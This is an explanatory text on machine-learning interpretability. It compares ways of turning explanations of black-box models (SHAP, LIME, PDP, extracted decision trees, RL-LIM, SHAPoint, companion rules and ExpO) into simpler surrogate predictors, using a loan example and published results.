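If an explanation describes a model well enough, a simpler model built from the explanation might be able to replace the original. The rule "approve if the applicant has a job and a credit history" agrees with the loan model on all 16 possible applicants, so the lender could use the rule instead. The best rule that uses only the job and the home agrees on 12 applicants, which is no better than refusing everyone. A more complex model limited to the same two features couldn't do better either, so it can't make up for a poor selection of features.

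Researchers have tried four main routes, which differ in what the simple model learns from and in how they score it.

| Route | What the simple model learns from | What it is scored on |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the selected features | True labels or the black box's outputs | Usually the same as in training |
| Imitate the black box everywhere | The black box's outputs | The black box's outputs |
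| Fit a new local model for each input | The black box's outputs | Both |
| Turn the explanations into a predictor | The explanations alone | Both |

For yes/no decisions, fidelity limits how much a rule's accuracy can differ from the black box's. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, so a rule that agrees with the black box on 95% of cases can be at most 5 percentage points more or less accurate. If all 16 applicants are equally common, the rule based on job and home agrees on 75% of cases, so its accuracy could be up to 25 points lower, or higher if the black box is often wrong.

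### Retraining on the selected features

The simplest way to build an interpretable model from an explanation is to rank the features, keep the top few and train a new model on them. *InSpecLearn4SDL* (2025) predicted the electrical conductivity of doped polymers this way, adding features one at a time in order of their SHAP ranking and training a new model after each addition. Validation error was lowest with 13 features. This procedure picks the number of features that gives the best predictions, which may be more than a person can take in.

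As with ROAR, accuracy after retraining is weak evidence of which features the original model used, because the new model can rely on other features. In *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features* (2025), removing the feature with the highest SHAP score and rerunning the model changed its F1 score of 0.7318 by only 0.0097.

One can also train the small model on the black box's outputs. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the features with the largest average absolute SHAP values and uses them to fit a linear model to a random forest's outputs. On seven datasets, the linear model's R² against the forest ranged from 0.40 for bike rentals to 0.98 for power plant output. Kim and colleagues measured R² on the records used for the fit, so it may be lower on new records.

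Their paper also proves that a feature can have a high SHAP ranking and a linear coefficient of zero. This happens if very low and very high values raise the prediction equally. The feature then does not improve a linear model, even though it matters a lot to the black box and was correctly selected.

Because these methods keep the same features for every record, the choice of features cannot leak the answer as L2X's selections did.

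### Extracting a decision tree

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, imitate the whole black box with one decision tree. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm runs short of data as the tree grows, because each split divides the training records into smaller groups. Their algorithm generates more inputs where it needs them:

1. Estimate how the inputs are distributed, using a mixture of normal distributions.
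2. Start with a single leaf. To split a leaf, draw new inputs that would reach it and query the black box on each.
3. Choose the feature and threshold that best separate the black box's answers.
4. Repeat with the leaf whose split helps most, until the tree reaches the chosen size.

For the loan model, the algorithm might split first on whether the applicant has a job. It would then generate enough applicants with jobs to find that credit history determines the model's decision for them.

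The table compares these trees with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm. All figures are F1 scores. The black box's score measures agreement with the true labels, while the trees' scores measure agreement with the black box's predictions.

| Data and black box | Black box, true labels | Extracted tree, fidelity | CART, fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, forest | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
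| Breast cancer, neural network | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Skin diseases, neural network | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer, forest | 0.749 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer, neural network | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The extracted trees had higher fidelity than CART on all 12 problems in the full comparison, though often only slightly. Fidelity measures agreement with the black box, so a tree can score well and still predict disease badly. In another experiment, a forest that predicted diabetes risk had an F1 score of only 0.24 against the true labels, and a perfect imitation of it would predict diabetes just as badly. Bastani and colleagues want to find faults in the black box, so the tree should reproduce them.

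A tree also gives short explanations of single predictions, since only the features on the path to one leaf affect the result. Those explanations are exact for the tree, but they hold for the black box only where the tree imitates it correctly.

### A new simple model for each input

A local model has to match the black box only near one input, so it can be simpler than a model of the whole black box. *RL-LIM* (Yoon, Arık and Pfister, 2019), later renamed LIMIS, trains a neural network to select the training records for each local model.

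For an input x, the network gives every training record a probability of selection. The method draws records with those probabilities and fits a linear model or a small decision tree, g_x, to the black box's outputs for them. The network learns by reinforcement learning to minimise

average of |f(x) − g_x(x)| + λ · (share of training records selected)

where f is the black box. Selecting too many records forces the simple model to fit regions that behave differently, while selecting too few makes it overfit. After training, the method uses the probabilities as weights, so it no longer draws records at random.

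The next table shows the results with XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, as the black box. The first three rows give mean absolute error (lower is better), and the last two give average precision (higher is better). "One simple model" is a single linear model or decision tree trained on the true labels. The last column gives the local models' R² against the black box.

| Dataset | Black box | RL-LIM | LIME | One simple model | RL-LIM's fidelity |
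|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog comments | 5.13 | 5.29 | 9.42 | 8.42 | 0.87 |
| Facebook comments | 24.18 | 22.92 | 35.20 | 24.64 | 0.71 |
| News popularity | 2,995 | 2,958 | 5,141 | 2,989 | 0.75 |
| Adult income | 0.810 | 0.801 | 0.621 | 0.639 | 0.99 |
| Weather | 0.713 | 0.707 | 0.618 | 0.584 | 0.97 |

In 16 of the 20 combinations of five datasets and four black boxes, LIME predicted the true labels worse than the single simple model did. RL-LIM did worse than the simple model in only one. Yoon and colleagues blame LIME's distance measure, which treats all features alike. In one of their artificial datasets, the sign of one feature determines which of two formulas applies. LIME treats records on both sides of zero as neighbours, so it mixes the two formulas.

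RL-LIM was more accurate than the black box in eight of the 20 cases. With a random forest on the Facebook data, its error was 22.65 and the forest's was 30.09, but its R² against the forest's predictions was only 0.44. RL-LIM's local models predicted better partly because they did not imitate the forest closely, so they are poor explanations of it.

The fidelity scores compare each local model with the black box only at the input the local model was built for. A local model can match the black box's output there and still be wrong about how that output would change if a feature changed. The method also isn't interpretable as a whole. A person can read each linear model, but a neural network chooses the records used to build it, and the linear models in these tests keep every feature.

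### Predictors made from explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test whether one can rebuild a model's predictions from explanations without training anything new. They turn each explanation method's results into one curve per feature that gives the feature's contribution at each of its values.

- **Partial dependence plots (PDP):** set the feature to a given value in many records and average the black box's outputs.
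- **Accumulated local effects (ALE):** measure how the output changes across small intervals of the feature, using only records in each interval, and add up the average changes.
- **SHAP:** sort the training records into 20 bins by the feature's value and average its SHAP scores in each bin.
- **LIME:** multiply each local coefficient by the feature's distance from its mean, then average in bins as for SHAP.

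The predictor adds up the curves:

g(x) = average output + Σ c_j(x_j)

where c_j is the curve for feature j, shifted so that its average is zero. Apart from the constant, the method fits nothing to the target, so a powerful learner can't make up for a poor explanation.

In the loan model, if all 16 applicants are equally common, the PDP gives an average score of 3.25 with a job and 1.25 without one. The overall average is 2.25, so having a job contributes +1 and lacking one −1. Credit history and home have the same curves as job, and savings contribute ±0.25. Adding these contributions to the overall average gives a predictor that scores an applicant with all four features at 2.25 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.5 and has an R² of 0.75 over all 16 applicants. This is the same surrogate that least squares gave when every mask had equal weight. Selbæk and Hammer prove that, when features are independent,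 adding up PDP curves gives the best additive approximation to the black box.

The experiments used 13 public tabular datasets, with 270 to 8,192 records and 5 to 57 features, and nine artificial designs. The black boxes were random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. For the real data, the table gives the R² against the black box on held-out records, before and after multiplying each curve by a fitted coefficient. The last column gives the unfitted predictors' AUC against the true labels, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

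| Predictor | R² against the black box | R² with fitted coefficients | AUC on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 1 | – | 0.917 |
| Additive spline model | – | – | 0.900 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Linear model | – | – | 0.883 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | 0.845 |

The additive spline model also adds up one smooth curve per feature, but it learns the curves directly from the true labels. It slightly outperformed the predictor derived from SHAP, and even a plain linear model outperformed the predictors derived from ALE and LIME. The AUC of 0.917 is an average over the four kinds of black box, so the best black box for a given dataset may have a larger lead.

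AUC makes the explanations look closer to the black box than R² does, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The linear surrogate for the loan decision, 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.25, had an R² of only 0.67, but its AUC against the model's decisions is 1 because it gives every approved applicant 0.75 and everyone else at most 0.25. An additive score can therefore rank cases well without reproducing an interaction.

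SHAP reproduced the black box better than PDP on 12 of the 13 real datasets. PDP was slightly better on all five artificial designs with independent features, as the theory predicts. To check that SHAP's advantage did not come from averaging within bins, Selbæk and Hammer applied the same averaging to the black box's own outputs. With fitted coefficients, the resulting curves reached an average R² of 0.781, compared with 0.823 for SHAP.

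They estimate from artificial data that leaving out the fitted coefficients lowers R² by only 1% to 2% at the correlations typical of tabular data. But on the real datasets, fitting the coefficients raised PDP's R² from 0.702 to 0.805, or about 15%, so adding up the plots without them can be much less faithful than the estimate suggests.

The test does not reward sparsity. Selbæk and Hammer point out that an explanation spread over forty features could score well and still be useless to a practitioner. On the spam dataset, for example, the predictor uses a curve for each of the 57 features. The test also averages local explanations into global curves, so it measures what SHAP and LIME convey about the model as a whole, not whether a short explanation of one prediction is right.

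Measures that do reward sparsity can rank damaged curves above the originals. Selbæk and Hammer added noise to the curves or shuffled their values, then checked whether various measures ranked the originals higher. Their own measure did so in 96.7% of comparisons and faithfulness correlation in 98.0%. A measure of how concentrated the scores are did so in only 34.6%, because noise tends to inflate the scores of a few features. Infidelity usually ranked the originals above the noisy curves, but it ranked the shuffled curves above the originals about 65% of the time.

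### Keeping only a few features

*SHAPoint* (Meirman, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) builds a sparse version of this kind of predictor. It trains boosted trees on all features and keeps the features with the largest average absolute SHAP values. For each of these, a small decision tree divides the feature's range into bins so that SHAP values are similar within each bin, and the method converts each bin's average SHAP value to a whole number of points. The points add up to a risk score like those doctors calculate by hand.

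On 70,000 heart-disease records, a three-feature version kept systolic blood pressure, age and cholesterol. A 57-year-old with a systolic pressure of 140 and normal cholesterol gets 10 points for blood pressure, 4 for age and 0 for cholesterol, out of a maximum of 20.

The next table shows the AUC on the true labels as the number of features grows.

| Features kept | Most bins per feature | Heart disease (11 features) | Breast cancer (30) | Intensive care (20) |
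|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.770 | 0.970 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.789 | 0.978 | 0.780 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.792 | 0.984 | 0.837 |

Two features were almost enough for breast cancer, but the intensive-care score was still improving with five features. Part of the gain from two features to three may come from the extra bin. In a separate test on a single split of the heart data, the score was 0.784 with three features and 0.799 for the boosted trees with all 11.

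Scores built from a black box were not always better than scores learned directly from the labels. FasterRisk, which learns from the labels, had a lower AUC on the heart data but a higher one on the breast cancer data at all three sizes. On the intensive-care data, it was better at the two smaller sizes and worse at the largest. Its scores could use more features within the same length limit, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the black box.

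### Companion rules

*Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) trains a list of rules that a person can use in place of the black box whenever one of them applies. The rules are trained on the true labels and are not meant to explain the black box. Training maximises the area under a curve that plots overall accuracy against the share of cases the rules handle.

In a customer credit example, one rule handles 40% of cases and lowers accuracy by 0.2%. Two rules handle 70% and lower it by 0.3%, while a list that handles every case lowers it by 2.8%. Most of that loss in accuracy comes from the last 30% of cases.

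Their rule list for predicting juvenile delinquency shows the same pattern. The last column gives the overall loss in percentage points, calculated by multiplying each rule's loss of accuracy by the share of cases it covers.

| Rule | Cases covered | Accuracy of the rule | Accuracy of the black box | Overall loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0 |
| 2 | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% | 0.2 |
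| 3 | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% | 1.1 |

The first rule has two conditions and is as accurate as the black box on five sixths of the children, while the fourth is barely more accurate than random guessing.

Pan and colleagues also asked 154 people, mostly students, to choose between a rule and a black box with a stated accuracy. About 80% accepted the rule if it was up to 4% less accurate in relative terms. When it was 5% less accurate, about another fifth of the participants switched to the black box. At least 30% still chose the rule when it was 25% less accurate. These were survey answers, so people with something at stake might choose differently.

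### Training the black box to be easier to explain

Developers can also change the black box so that simple models fit it better. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, propose a method called ExpO, which adds a penalty during training:

total loss = prediction error + γ · (average squared gap between the network and a local linear model)

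For each training input, ExpO samples nearby points, fits a linear model to the network's outputs there and measures how far the linear model's predictions are from those outputs. The weight γ controls how strongly this error affects the network.

The table shows the results for six datasets. The prediction error is the mean squared error against the true values, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1. The LIME gap is the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and those of LIME's linear models on nearby inputs.

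| Dataset | Error, normal training | Error, ExpO | LIME gap, normal training | LIME gap, ExpO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.041 | 0.011 |
| Crime rates | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.110 | 0.079 |
| Housing | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| Music | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.112 | 0.066 |
| Red wine | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.0025 |
| Song release years | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.029 |

ExpO reduced the gap by 28% to 92% without a clear loss of accuracy on any of these datasets. The penalty may also have helped prevent overfitting, since the error in predicting song release years fell by a statistically significant amount.

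In a user study, participants tried to raise a predicted house price by changing one feature at a time, guided by the explanations. They needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the normally trained one. Of the 54 participants whose results Plumb and colleagues analysed, 28 found the ExpO model's explanations more useful and 11 preferred the normally trained model's.

A smaller gap does not guarantee a shorter explanation, because the penalty allows the local linear model to use every feature, though in one housing example the number of non-zero coefficients after rounding fell from 11 to 7. Plumb and colleagues note that one could penalise the gap to a sparse linear model instead. ExpO and the methods that train models to have a low SEV all require control over training, so they can't help with a model that a lender already uses.

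### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, and any other explanation must be wrong about some inputs. Rudin also argues that interpretable models often predict about as well as black boxes on tabular data with meaningful features.

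Selbæk and Hammer reply that the black boxes had the highest AUC in their results, at 0.917, compared with 0.900 for the additive spline model and 0.895 for the predictor derived from SHAP. They therefore argue that keeping the black box and explaining it preserves the extra accuracy and gives up little of what the interpretable model would have shown.

The black box was only slightly more accurate in that study. Given 1,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative case, it would rank about 917 correctly and the spline model about 900. ASTRID's results on credit approval data also suggest a small advantage, since removing all dependence between features within each class lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points.

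The claim that little is lost is harder to defend. The SHAP curves predict the true outcomes well, with an AUC of 0.895, but their R² against the black box is 0.80, so they leave a fifth of the variation in its outputs unexplained. If an interaction caused a particular refusal, the curves may not show it. The spline model's curves are the model itself, so they describe every one of its decisions exactly. Neither set of curves is sparse, because each covers dozens of features.

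The black box has a larger advantage on other datasets. On the income data used by Yoon and colleagues, the best black box had an average precision of 0.825, compared with 0.639 for a single decision tree. A single tree is a weak baseline, though, and an additive model might have come closer. On their news data, a linear model had a lower error than three of the four black boxes. The performance lost by using an interpretable model therefore depends on the dataset and the interpretable model, so a lender would have to train both kinds of model on its own records to measure it.

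Rudin's advice is for people who can choose the model. An auditor, a regulator or a refused applicant usually has to deal with the model the lender chose. A more accurate interpretable model would not show them why the lender's model refused the loan, so they would still need a faithful explanation of that model.
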